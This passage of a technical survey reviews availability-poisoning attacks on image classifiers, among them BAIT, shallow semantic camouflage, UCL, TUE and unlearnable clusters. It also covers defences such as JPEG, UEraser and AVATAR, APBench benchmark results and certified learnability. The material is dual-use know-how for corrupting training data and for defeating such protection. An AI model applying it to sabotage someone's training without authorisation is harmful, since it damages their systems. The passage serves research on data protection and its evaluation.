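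$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x^i+\delta^j),\, y^j\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\, y^i\big)$$

Here $x^i$ is an image of class $i$, $y^i$ is its label, $\delta^i$ is that class's perturbation, and $j$ is a different class. The constraint on the right simulates training, in which a model learns to label cats with cat noise as "cat". In the objective on the left, the poisoner adds dog noise to a picture of a cat and adjusts the noise until the surrogate classifies the picture as "dog". After many rounds with different pairs of classes, the dog noise affects the surrogate's prediction more than the picture's content does.

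The attacker uses the wrong labels only to make the noise. In the released images, dogs carry the noise made for their class and keep the label "dog". The trainer's network can then predict every label from the noise, so using what it has learned about how dogs look does less to reduce its training error.

The poisoner chooses the wrong classes in order of difficulty, starting with the one the surrogate considers most likely, then random ones, and finally the least likely. Against the pretrained ResNet-18, accuracy was 23.7% after the first stage alone, 20.6% after two stages and 14.4% after all three.

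The main BAIT experiments favour the poisoner, who made the noise on the same pretrained network that the trainer then used. The noise still worked when the trainer used a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100, leaving accuracy at 20.6%. Noise computed on CIFAR-10 also cut accuracy on a dataset of flower photographs to 25%, compared with 44% to 48% for five rival attacks.

JPEG compression is a bigger problem for BAIT. At quality 20 accuracy was only 27%, but at quality 10 it rose to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for clean images with the same compression. Quality 10 is the usual setting for this defence. *When Priors Backfire* plays down the result because quality 10 leaves visible artefacts, but the trainer has no reason to care how the images look. BAIT also adds the same noise to every image of a class, and orthogonal projection has been very effective against noise of that kind.

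Some trainers freeze the early layers of a pretrained network and fine-tune the rest. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a ResNet-18, whose layers form four blocks. Models trained on AR-poisoned images reached 12% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the last two blocks frozen. With the first two frozen, they reached 79%, compared with 91% for clean images.

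Their explanation is that early pretrained layers respond mainly to the broad, smooth patterns of natural pictures and filter out finer noise. In the first two stages of a frozen network, the features of clean and poisoned images had a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The explanation fits AR's fine texture well but fits EM less well, because EM's patterns vary slowly across the image and yet EM also lost much of its effect.

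Their attack, shallow semantic camouflage (SSC), makes the surrogate filter images in a similar way. While the surrogate trains, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f'(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|G\big(h(x+\delta)\big) - G\big(h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\big\|^2$$

The surrogate's early layers produce features $h$, and a frozen reference network produces features $h_{\text{ref}}$. Each layer has many *channels*, each a map of where a particular pattern occurs in the image. The Gram matrix $G$ records which channels tend to be active together, regardless of position. The penalty therefore keeps the surrogate's early layers close to the reference network's, and the poisoner has to find noise that gets through them and still lowers the classification loss.

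SSC reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 32.96% when the network was pretrained on ImageNet and its early layers were frozen. The seven other attacks in the comparison reduced it to between 47% and 67%. BAIT was not included, so its result and SSC's do not show which attack is stronger. Accuracy under SSC was 23% after pretraining on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and 38% after pretraining on CIFAR-100. It rose to 55% when Wang and colleagues pretrained the early layers to recognise objects especially well, which a trainer could also do.

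They also tried tailoring ordinary noise to one set of pretrained weights. The noise limited accuracy to 28% when the trainer used exactly those weights, but accuracy reached at least 45% with others. An owner rarely knows which model a future scraper will download.

### Training without labels

A trainer who scrapes millions of pictures may not have labels for them. *Contrastive learning* teaches a network to recognise two randomly altered copies of one picture as a pair. For a batch of $B$ pictures, a simple version of the loss is

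$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log \frac{e^{s(z_i,\, z'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{B} e^{s(z_i,\, z'_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the features of the two copies of picture $i$, $s$ measures their similarity, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when each copy is more similar to its partner than to copies of other pictures. The trainer can later use far fewer labels to fit a simple classifier to the features.

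A shortcut that only marks the class is of limited use here, because the network has to tell one dog picture from another. UCL, the attack that appeared as CP in the detection tests, applies the error-minimising idea to the contrastive loss. The poisoner adjusts each picture's noise until the network can easily match the two copies without learning as much about the objects. The noise has to survive the crops and colour changes that produce the copies.

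UCL is much less effective against trainers who use labels. TUE, by Ren and colleagues, therefore also aims to make the noise linearly separable by class. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* places TUE, AUE and AAP in a small group of attacks meant to work across different training methods.

Qin and colleagues tested UCL and TUE against two contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2. The dataset is almost certainly CIFAR-10, since 83% would be too high for CIFAR-100, but they don't name it beside the results.

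| Defence | UCL, SimCLR | UCL, MoCo-v2 | TUE, SimCLR | TUE, MoCo-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.8% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| Greyscale | 46.9% | 53.3% | 56.4% | 65.0% |
| JPEG | 66.8% | 65.4% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| UEraser-Lite | 68.4% | 72.1% | 66.6% | 74.8% |
| AVATAR | 83.2% | 83.1% | 84.2% | 82.5% |

Neither poison reduces accuracy to near the 10% expected from guessing. TUE's wider reach also makes it somewhat weaker than UCL, leaving accuracy 10 to 13 points higher. Greyscale has no useful effect, perhaps because contrastive training usually converts some of the copies to greyscale, so noise that depended on colour would already have failed. AVATAR restores accuracy to over 80% in all four cases.

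Dilution is a problem for these attacks too. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, SimCLR reached 80% accuracy against AUE and 84% to 86% against the two versions of AAP.

### When the owner cannot guess the labels

The opposite problem arises when the trainer has labels and the owner doesn't know them. An owner might add one kind of noise to holiday photos and another to portraits, while the trainer labels both by age. The noise would then be a poor predictor of the label.

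Unlearnable clusters, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, replace the unknown classes with groups of similar pictures. The poisoner runs the images through a surrogate and groups them by their features. All images in a group $c$ then share one perturbation, which the poisoner chooses to minimise

$$\sum_{x \in c} \big\| h(x+\delta_c) - \mu_{g(c)} \big\|$$

Here $h$ gives the surrogate's features, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of group $c$, and $g$ assigns each group another group as its target. The noise pushes all the images in a group towards where the target group's features normally lie. TAP similarly pushes dogs towards ships, but it uses class names, which this method doesn't need.

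This should work best when pictures that look alike mostly get the same label. If the trainer's classes cut across the groups, each kind of noise appears with several labels and is a poor shortcut, although the misplaced features may still interfere with learning. *One for All*, which is also designed to work without knowing the trainer's labels, shows how much this generality can weaken protection. A randomly initialised ResNet-18 trained on its poisoned images reached 41% accuracy, compared with 10% to 16% for the other attacks tested.

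### Other tasks

Poison made for classification can leave other uses of the same images almost unharmed, as Ye and colleagues found with segmentation. A pattern that identifies one of ten classes carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. Outlining a dog takes far more information, because the network has to decide whether each pixel belongs to the dog. A poison for segmentation would therefore need noise that varies with the objects' positions.

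Face verification is more worrying for people who protect their selfies. A verification system decides whether two photos show the same person, even if that person was not in the training set. In Huang and colleagues' WebFace experiment, the model recognised the 50 protected people only 16% of the time. It could still verify them well, though not quite as well as the others, because it had learned to compare faces by training on the 10,525 unprotected people.

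Verification collapsed only when Huang and colleagues poisoned all of WebFace, which no one can do by protecting only their own photos. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a random matching pair scores higher than a random non-matching one, fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, close to the 0.5 that guessing gives.

### The images stay fixed while the trainer can wait

Radiya-Dixit, Hong, Carlini and Tramèr (2022) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that poisoning has a general weakness because owners cannot revise an image after releasing it. A photo perturbed once has to defeat every model that anyone later trains on it, whereas a trainer can store the photo and try again whenever a better method appears.

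"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" tested Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that perturb face photos so that recognition systems fail to identify the person. It considered two kinds of trainer, and both succeeded. One knows nothing about the tools and waits for better face recognition models, which are less sensitive to the old perturbations. The other has access to the tool, perturbs other photos with it and trains a model to ignore the changes. A better tool can protect future photos but not those already collected, so this isn't an ordinary arms race in which each side can answer the other's latest move.

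Fawkes and LowKey are not quite availability poisons, because they protect individuals within a system that otherwise works, but the same argument applies to availability poisons. For example, EM, REM and TUE were all less effective against pretrained models, which are commonly used and were not designed as a defence.

The strongest reply is that even temporary protection can be worth having, because it can make unauthorised training harder. Ten-step adversarial training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, and strong JPEG compression lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine points. *Beyond Full Poisoning* adds that a trainer who detects a poisoned source will probably throw it away, which is what the owner wanted. This reply is most convincing when the trainer has plenty of other images. It is weaker for an artist whose style the trainer specifically wants,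 or for a person someone wants to identify.

Delaying a trainer can also be valuable. If a collection of product photos loses half its commercial value every two years, a trainer who has to wait four years loses three quarters of that value. Photos of faces keep their value longer, since a photo from 2021 can still identify most adults years later.

So far, however, the delays have been short. Huang and colleagues reported in their own paper that adversarial training brought accuracy on EM back to 79%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues nearly eliminated REM's effect within about a year of its publication by using a larger radius. Once a defence is public, running JPEG or a downloaded purifier over a whole scrape takes little compute compared with training.

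Owners could also keep improving the poison on their new uploads, which helps an illustrator whose recent work matters most. For someone trying to stay unrecognised, the old photos remain a problem. Once a trainer can remove the poison from them, the newer poison has to work in a class that mixes clean and poisoned images.

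## APBench, the shared benchmark, and its results

Four teams tested DeepConfuse with the same network and budget and got accuracies between 16% and 41%. To find out whether a newer attack is stronger than an older one, researchers therefore have to rerun both under the same conditions instead of comparing the numbers in the two papers.

### An earlier warning

Researchers had already found this problem with other kinds of poisoning. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested two targeted attacks and two backdoors. They first imitated each attack's original experiment and got success rates between 69% and 92%. Then they changed one condition at a time.

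One of the targeted attacks, feature collision, alters training images until the network's features for them almost match those of one chosen test image. The network then tends to misclassify that test image. The attack worked in 92% of trials, but in 51% when the trainer used the standard optimiser and random crops and flips. Under the same change, the success rate of a related attack called convex polytope fell from 88% to 19%. Simply mirroring the chosen test image left to right reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%.

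The original experiments also used different perturbation budgets. The convex polytope paper compared its own attack, which had a fixed $\ell_\infty$ limit, with a version of feature collision that had none. All the attacks became less effective when Schwarzschild and colleagues limited them to 8/255.

Some of the original results also rested on very few trials. If an attack succeeds in a share $p$ of $N$ trials, the standard error is

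$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

One of the backdoor papers used ten trials on CIFAR-10. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten trials, compared with 5 points with the 100 trials that Schwarzschild and colleagues ran.

In their own benchmark, the ranking of attacks depended on the setting. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the pretrained network, 8.5% when the trainer used a different one, and 2% when the trainer started from random parameters. In that last setting, Witches' Brew did best, at 26%.

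Schwarzschild and colleagues left out attacks on overall accuracy, which few people had then tried on neural networks. Such attacks are easier to measure in one respect, because each trained network can be tested on thousands of images. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the standard error from the choice of images is at most half a percentage point. But the optimiser, augmentation, network and budget can still change the result.

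### How APBench works

Qin and colleagues released APBench as a preprint in August 2023 and published the journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Both versions include the same number of attacks and defences. The APBench figures below come from the preprint.

A test has four steps:

1. Choose an attack, a dataset and a budget, and generate a poisoned copy of the training set.
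2. Choose a defence. Most defences run during training, but AVATAR first produces a purified copy of the images.
3. Train a network on the result.
4. Measure its accuracy on the clean test set.

In the main tests, every training image is poisoned and the trainer uses a ResNet-18. The surrogate is usually a ResNet-18 too. NTGA is an exception because APBench uses the poisoned CIFAR-10 images released by NTGA's inventors, who made them with a different convolutional surrogate. For DeepConfuse, APBench uses the released generator.

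| Part of APBench | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 | DeepConfuse, EM, REM, HYPO, NTGA, TAP |
| Attacks with other budgets | LSP ($\ell_2$ norm of 1.30), AR ($\ell_2$ norm of 1.00), OPS (one pixel) |
| Attacks on training without labels | UCL, TUE |
| Ordinary augmentation | Crops and flips, CutOut, CutMix, MixUp |
| Image processing | Gaussian blur, two-bit colour, greyscale, JPEG at quality 10 |
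| Purification | AVATAR |
| Changes to training | UEraser-Lite, UEraser-Max, adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, 100 classes of ImageNet |
| Networks | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, SENet-18, MobileNetV2, DenseNet-121, ViT-small, CaiT-small |

The last two networks are vision transformers, which Qin and colleagues added in version 1.1 because a poisoner can't know what architecture the trainer will choose. The other five are convolutional.

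Only EM, REM and LSP run on all four datasets. AR and OPS run on all except ImageNet, and the other four attacks on labelled data run only on CIFAR-10.

Each defence uses one default setting against all attacks, as an attack-agnostic defence should, but the number of training passes varies between defences.

### CIFAR-10, attack by attack

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18. Training on clean images gave 94.32%.

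| Attack | No defence | Greyscale | Two-bit colour | JPEG | Adversarial training | AVATAR | UEraser-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | 15.19 | 85.55 | 67.73 | 83.57 | 76.85 | 82.10 | 92.17 |
| EM | 20.78 | 92.03 | 37.94 | 80.72 | 82.51 | 75.62 | 93.61 |
| REM | 17.47 | 92.27 | 58.60 | 85.44 | 77.46 | 82.42 | 92.43 |
| HYPO | 70.38 | 63.35 | 74.82 | 85.21 | 81.49 | 85.94 | 88.44 |
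| NTGA | 22.76 | 70.41 | 59.32 | 68.72 | 69.70 | 86.22 | 86.78 |
| TAP | 6.27 | 11.01 | 70.75 | 84.08 | 79.92 | 87.75 | 79.05 |
| LSP | 13.06 | 64.70 | 53.86 | 80.14 | 81.38 | 76.90 | 92.83 |
| AR | 11.74 | 35.17 | 36.14 | 84.75 | 81.15 | 88.60 | 90.12 |
| OPS | 14.69 | 19.88 | 37.32 | 78.48 | 14.95 | 66.16 | 77.99 |

**DeepConfuse** does serious damage without a defence, but every defence in the table except two-bit colour brings accuracy above 75%.

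**EM and REM** depend so heavily on colour that converting the images to greyscale nearly cancels them. Against REM, UEraser-Max is only 0.16 points better than greyscale, which takes almost no computation. REM was designed to survive adversarial training, and it lowers accuracy five points further than EM under that defence, but the resulting model is still useful at 77% accuracy.

HYPO is weak even without a defence, as it was in its own paper. Converting the images to greyscale lowers the trained model's accuracy, probably because it removes useful colour information but leaves the poison in place.

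NTGA is the hardest of the $\ell_\infty$ attacks to undo with simple defences. JPEG, greyscale and adversarial training each restore accuracy to only about 70%. But other teams got much better results. Zhu, Yu and Gao, for example, reached at least 83.8% on NTGA with image compression, so the low figures may be due more to the benchmark's set-up than to the attack.

Models trained on TAP-poisoned data have the lowest accuracy without a defence. Greyscale raises it by less than five points, while JPEG raises it to 84%. A trainer who tried only greyscale would conclude that EM is harmless and TAP nearly unbeatable, although TAP is slightly easier than EM to remove with JPEG.

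**LSP** perturbations consist of coloured blocks, which converting images to greyscale only partly removes. UEraser-Max almost restores clean accuracy, perhaps because it shuffles the colour channels and applies strong, uneven changes to brightness and contrast.

**AR** resists greyscale and two-bit colour, but not JPEG.

**OPS** is the exception among the nine attacks. Adversarial training against it leaves accuracy at 14.95%, no better than training without a defence, and no defence raises accuracy above 79%.

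Ordinary augmentation helps more against OPS than against any other attack. MixUp raised accuracy to 49%, CutOut to 53% and CutMix to 65%. Excluding HYPO, which hardly needed a defence, the best result on the other attacks was 43%, with MixUp on REM, and neither CutOut nor CutMix got above 27%. CutOut sometimes hides the altered pixel. With CutMix, that pixel comes entirely from one of the two images, so it can't indicate the proportions of the mixed label.

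Gaussian blur had almost no effect, and its settings explain why. APBench uses a filter of 3 by 3 pixels with a standard deviation of 0.1. If that is in pixels, as is usual, the weight of a neighbouring pixel relative to the central one is

$$e^{-1/(2 \times 0.1^2)} = e^{-50} \approx 2 \times 10^{-22}$$

so the filter returns the original image. Accuracy with this blur nevertheless differed from accuracy without a defence by up to eight points, which must come from chance or from other differences in training. Gaps of that size elsewhere in the table may therefore mean little.

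### How solid is UEraser's lead?

With JPEG compression as the defence, test accuracy ranges from 68.72% to 85.44% across the nine attacks. Accuracy with JPEG reaches only about 85% even on clean images, so the compression must have removed nearly all of the poison from DeepConfuse, REM, HYPO, TAP and AR.

UEraser-Max doesn't have this ceiling and has the highest accuracy against seven of the nine attacks. AVATAR is better on TAP, and JPEG is half a point better on OPS.

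The same five researchers developed UEraser and APBench. Researchers usually know best how to get good results from their own method, and other teams have reported much lower results for UEraser on some attacks. On REM, UEraser-Max reached 92% in APBench, whereas Zhu, Miao and colleagues got 70% with UEraser, and Wang and colleagues, who were testing their DUNE attack, got 43%.

APBench may also understate how well the rival defences can do. The team that developed BridgePure got 88.5% with AVATAR on EM and 87.9% on OPS, compared with 75.62% and 66.16% in APBench. APBench's version of AVATAR adds noise only up to step 60 of a 1,000-step schedule, and more noise might have removed more of the poison. With adversarial training at the same radius as APBench, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got at least 84% against nine poisons, more than APBench reports for any poison. UEraser-Max's lead therefore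 depends partly on how Qin and colleagues ran the other defences, though these results don't show that any of them is better.

### Harder datasets

The results on the other datasets look less favourable to the trainer. These are the figures, again in per cent, for the attacks that Qin and colleagues tested on those datasets.

| Dataset and clean-trained accuracy | Attack | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | UEraser-Max |
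|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 75.36 | EM | 3.03 | 59.14 | 58.71 | 68.81 |
| | REM | 3.73 | 57.47 | 55.60 | 67.72 |
| | LSP | 2.56 | 39.45 | 52.82 | 68.31 |
| | AR | 1.87 | 16.13 | 54.73 | 55.95 |
| SVHN, 96.03 | EM | 10.33 | 65.66 | 86.14 | 90.24 |
| | REM | 14.02 | 19.59 | 90.58 | 88.26 |
| | LSP | 12.16 | 16.90 | 84.06 | 90.64 |
| | AR | 19.23 | 10.00 | 92.46 | 90.07 |
| ImageNet subset, 72.44 | EM | 2.94 | 12.20 | 31.73 | 44.07 |
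| | REM | 3.66 | 3.95 | 40.98 | 42.14 |
| | LSP | 38.52 | 25.18 | 36.83 | 63.28 |

Greyscale is the clearest case of a defence that doesn't carry over between datasets. Against REM, it restored accuracy to 92% on CIFAR-10, but only to 20% on SVHN and 4% on ImageNet. Whether a poison depends on colour evidently varies with the images as well as the attack's formula, because the optimisation puts the shortcut wherever the surrogate learns it most easily.

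On SVHN, JPEG does slightly better than UEraser-Max against REM and AR. House numbers are large, simple shapes that remain readable after heavy compression, so JPEG reduces accuracy less on them than on photographs of animals.

Recovery is weakest on the ImageNet subset. Against EM, UEraser-Max reaches 99% of clean-trained accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 61% on the ImageNet subset, and against REM it reaches 58% there. An owner who could poison the whole training set would still lower the accuracy of a trainer using UEraser-Max by 28 to 30 percentage points on that subset.

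Some of that loss may be due to the defences. The subset has only 200 training images per class, and a network trained on so few may struggle with UEraser's strong distortions even when the images aren't poisoned. Qin and colleagues also didn't test AVATAR or adversarial training, two of their strongest defences, on the ImageNet subset.

LSP's 38.52% without a defence is odd, since Ye and colleagues got 4.4% with LSP on 100 ImageNet classes. The budget might explain it. An $\ell_2$ norm of 1.30 allows a typical change of 6 steps out of 255 to every value of a 32 by 32 image. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, the same norm allows a typical change of

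$$\frac{1.30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \times 255 \approx 0.85$$

or less than one step. If Qin and colleagues kept the norm at 1.30 for the larger images, they tested a much fainter poison than the one on CIFAR-10.

### Larger budgets

Qin and colleagues also tested four attacks on CIFAR-10 with larger budgets. They doubled the budget for EM and REM to 16/255 and raised the $\ell_2$ norm to 1.74 for LSP and 1.50 for AR. Each cell gives the accuracy at the usual budget and then at the larger one.

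| Attack | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | UEraser-Max | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 20.78 → 18.74 | 92.03 → 76.76 | 80.72 → 55.96 | 93.61 → 88.09 | 82.51 → 77.82 |
| REM | 17.47 → 19.80 | 92.27 → 83.65 | 85.44 → 80.07 | 92.43 → 80.36 | 77.46 → 75.64 |
| LSP | 13.06 → 15.83 | 64.70 → 37.60 | 80.14 → 42.83 | 92.83 → 87.20 | 81.38 → 77.92 |
| AR | 11.74 → 11.20 | 35.17 → 26.10 | 84.75 → 78.24 | 90.12 → 68.42 | 81.15 → 70.14 |

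The extra budget makes hardly any difference without a defence, because accuracy is already close to chance. It can matter much more when a defence is used. On LSP, for example, accuracy with JPEG falls 37 points when the norm grows by only a third. A test without defences would therefore miss most of what the poisoner gains from a larger budget.

According to the preprint, the larger budgets significantly reduce accuracy for all defences. That is a bit too strong, since adversarial training loses less than two points on REM. It loses five points on EM, which is also small given that a perturbation of 16/255 is twice the usual radius and the theorem of Tao and colleagues no longer applies.

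The stronger attacks also change the images more visibly. Qin and colleagues think this makes such attacks hard to carry out in practice, but that depends on the images' owner. A photographer selling prints probably can't accept visible noise, whereas someone posting party photos might not mind it.

### Other networks

A poisoner who computes noise on a ResNet-18 needs it to work on whatever network the trainer uses. In the preprint's tests, ResNet-50, SENet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121 all reached only 12% to 21% accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 poisoned with EM, REM, LSP or AR. LSP and AR need no surrogate, so only the EM and REM results show whether noise transfers from one network to another.

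The defences also transferred, but their order changed. These are the ranges over the four networks:

| Attack | Greyscale | JPEG | UEraser-Max | AVATAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 77–86% | 71–79% | 82–86% | 74–78% |
| REM | 81–87% | 72–79% | 91–93% | 83–84% |
| LSP | 61–69% | 72–77% | 92–93% | 75–78% |
| AR | 26–34% | 68–81% | 73–82% | 82–90% |

On AR, UEraser-Max was slightly better than AVATAR with a ResNet-18, but AVATAR was better by between 5 and 9 points with all four of the other networks. On EM, UEraser-Max fell from 94% with the ResNet-18 to between 82% and 86% with the others, and greyscale beat it on SENet-18 and, very narrowly, on DenseNet-121. Overall, UEraser-Max came first in 10 of the 16 combinations of attack and network.

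MobileNetV2 often has the lowest accuracy of the four networks. It is a small network designed for phones, so its accuracy on clean images is probably lower too, and the poison may not be the reason.

### Do norm-bounded poisons fail?

Qin and colleagues conclude that perturbations limited by traditional norms are ineffective against UEraser and AVATAR, and that even simple compression can remove their effect. In the abstract, they describe the "glaring inadequacy" of existing attacks for protecting privacy.

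The CIFAR-10 table mostly supports APBench's description of the attacks as "ineffective". For every attack except OPS, at least one defence restores accuracy to more than 86%. The tests on partly poisoned sets and on training without labels also favour the trainer. But EM and REM remain fairly effective against every defence tested on the ImageNet subset, whose pictures resemble web photographs more than CIFAR-10's thumbnails do. "Ineffective" is too strong a word for an attack that still lowers accuracy by nearly 30 points after the best available defence.

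The benchmark also can't show that the norm limit is the cause, because all its attacks have one. Testing this would require attacks without a limit, such as CUDA or DUNE. In the later tests by Wang and colleagues, JPEG worked well against every attack except those two. This is better evidence for the conclusion than anything in APBench, and it fits the preprint's suggestion that future attacks should try larger, more meaningful changes to images.

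The attacks in APBench could not have been designed to counter most of the defences either. They were published between 2019 and 2022, while image shortcut squeezing, UEraser and AVATAR all date from 2023. This is the right comparison for an owner whose photos are already online, since the trainer can choose a defence after the photos are published, but it is out of date for judging what a poisoner could achieve today.

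### What APBench lacks

The project's page links to a leaderboard and invites others to contribute methods. But in April 2026, Qin and colleagues' GitHub repository still listed the same nine attacks on labelled data and the same four families of defence. The only additions announced there were the two transformers. A leaderboard based on that code would omit most of the methods published since 2024.

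The missing attacks from 2024 include Liu and colleagues' SEM, GUE, the AUE and AAP attacks from *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, and Fang, Li and colleagues' min-max-min method from *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*. VTG followed in 2025. The attacks from 2026 include DUNE, MI-UE, BAIT from *When Priors Backfire*, SSC, and FUSE from *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization*. *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, the August 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues, cites others, such as T2UE, which generates unlearnable examples from text descriptions.

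The defences missing from APBench are mainly purification methods. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang and colleagues divide current defences into image processing, changes to training, and purification with generative models. APBench includes several of the first two kinds but only AVATAR from the third, leaving out D-VAE, LE, BridgePure and ECLIPSE. Outside purification, it also lacks COIN and orthogonal projection.

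These omissions make OPS look harder to undo, and the standard defences look stronger, than other tests suggest. OPS looks like the hardest attack to undo in APBench, where the best defence against it reaches 78%, but orthogonal projection reached 88% in one team's tests and D-VAE reached 89.5% in another's. Against DUNE, which APBench leaves out, the best of the standard defences reached only 58% on CIFAR-10, far below the 78% for OPS.

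Without an up-to-date shared benchmark, researchers have gone back to building their own comparisons, as Wang and colleagues did for DUNE and Ye and colleagues did for their Unlearnable Distance. The two comparisons share several attacks and defences with APBench, but each team chose its own settings. Their results are therefore hard to compare with each other, which is much the same problem that APBench was meant to solve.

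## Measuring protection beyond test accuracy

If a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned images classifies only 10% of clean test images correctly, that training run failed, but a different network, augmentation or random seed might still do much better. Several teams have therefore proposed measures that don't depend on the accuracy of a single trained model.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, showed that a single low test accuracy can be very misleading. A ResNet-18 trained on EM-poisoned CIFAR-10 had about 10% accuracy. When they fine-tuned it on 5% to 10% of the clean training images, keeping its weights very close to their starting values, its accuracy rose to nearly 80%.

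### Certified learnability

The same team proposed an upper limit on clean accuracy that holds for many networks at once. The owner first trains a surrogate on the finished poisoned set, which gives weights $\hat\theta$. Adding random noise to every weight produces a slightly different network, whose accuracy on clean images is $A(\hat\theta+\varepsilon)$. The *certified $(q,\eta)$-learnability* is

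$$l_{(q,\eta)} = \inf\big\{t : \Pr[A(\hat\theta+\varepsilon) \le t] \ge \bar q\big\}, \qquad \bar q = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and "inf" means the smallest such $t$. The guarantee is that if someone shifts the surrogate's weights by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most $\eta$ and then adds this noise, the resulting network has an accuracy of at most $l_{(q,\eta)}$ with probability at least $q$.

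The owner only has to sample around the surrogate. Shifting the centre of the noise by $\eta$ can reduce the probability of an outcome from $\bar q$ to no less than $q$, so using the stricter $\bar q$ allows for every such shift. With $q=0.9$, $\eta=1$ and $\sigma=0.8$, $\bar q$ is about 0.994. Wang and colleagues draw 1,000 noisy networks, test each on clean images, sort the accuracies and take one near the top, at a rank chosen to give 99% confidence.

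With 1,000 draws, this method can't certify distances above roughly $1.3\sigma$, because $\bar q$ is then too close to 1 to estimate. More noise extends the distance but also damages the networks, so a low limit is easy to get and not very informative. Wang and colleagues therefore train the surrogate with random noise on its weights, so it tolerates more noise later. For a given poison, this usually raises the certified value, which they count as an improvement because the value is then closer to the best accuracy a trainer could reach.

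They also use weight noise to make a new poison, *provably unlearnable examples* (PUE):

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f'_{\theta+\varepsilon}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

PUE averages EM's objective over random changes to the surrogate's weights. It aims to produce a poison that works on all networks with weights close to the surrogate's. PUE uses class-wise noise because training did not converge well with sample-wise noise, and it takes about 40 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10.

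At a distance of 1.0, the published certified values for PUE are 13.7% on CIFAR-10, 1.5% on CIFAR-100 and 1.6% on 100 ImageNet classes, all close to random guessing. To compare poisons, Wang and colleagues adjust the values for differences in the surrogates' own accuracy. The last column of this table gives the values without that adjustment. The figures are for CIFAR-10 at a distance of 1.0, with surrogates trained on the finished poisons.

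| Poison | Surrogate's own accuracy | Certified value, as published | Certified value, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 10.32% | 13.43% | 13.43% |
| EM, class-wise | 9.38% | 14.33% | 13.39% |
| OPS | 10.60% | 13.65% | 13.93% |

The adjustment makes sense for comparing how much noise can raise accuracy, but an adjusted value is no longer a limit on accuracy. In another comparison in the paper, the adjusted value drops to 5.7%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. Without the adjustment, PUE has no advantage over EM in the table.

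### What the certificate leaves out

Models outside the certified region have no guarantee, and the region itself is of limited use because the certificate describes typical random draws, which trained networks are not. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so noise with $\sigma=0.8$ typically moves it a distance of $0.8 \times \sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 2{,}650$. When Wang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s separately on PUE, the differences between them had a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight, which puts two such networks about 33 apart. They argue that the noise easily covers differences of this size. This is true for each weight taken separately, but with 11 million weights, almost no random draw lands within 33 of the centre.

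The guarantee can hold even if a network very close to the surrogate has 80% accuracy, provided that adding noise to that network's weights usually ruins its accuracy. Something similar happened with an EM surrogate trained without weight noise. Its unadjusted certified value was 13.7% at a distance of 1.0, but fine-tuning on a fifth of the clean training set raised its accuracy to nearly 60% within a distance of 2.0. The PUE surrogate reached only 13%.

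Ordinary defences show the gap more clearly. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 85.03% accuracy when the training images were poisoned with PUE and 84.97% when they were clean. Changing the architecture can also defeat the protection. In their SoK review, Zhang and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, on PUE and got about 75%, close to the 77.6% it reached when trained on clean data. The certificate for a ResNet-18 cannot cover a transformer, because the two networks have different sets of weights.

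The review warns that certified values may be far below the accuracy a trainer can reach. Derui Wang and Minhui Xue, who co-wrote the review, also helped develop the certificate. When Wang and colleagues presented the method in 2025, they listed coverage, tightness and efficiency as things to improve.

The name "provably unlearnable" is misleading because the proof covers randomly perturbed copies of one surrogate network, while a data owner wants to know about networks that someone has trained to be accurate.

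### Recovery tests

In a recovery test, the tester searches for good networks near the poisoned one instead of sampling at random. The tester fine-tunes the poisoned network on clean images, and after each step pulls the weights back if they have moved more than $\eta$ from their starting values. The result is a curve of clean accuracy against the distance allowed.

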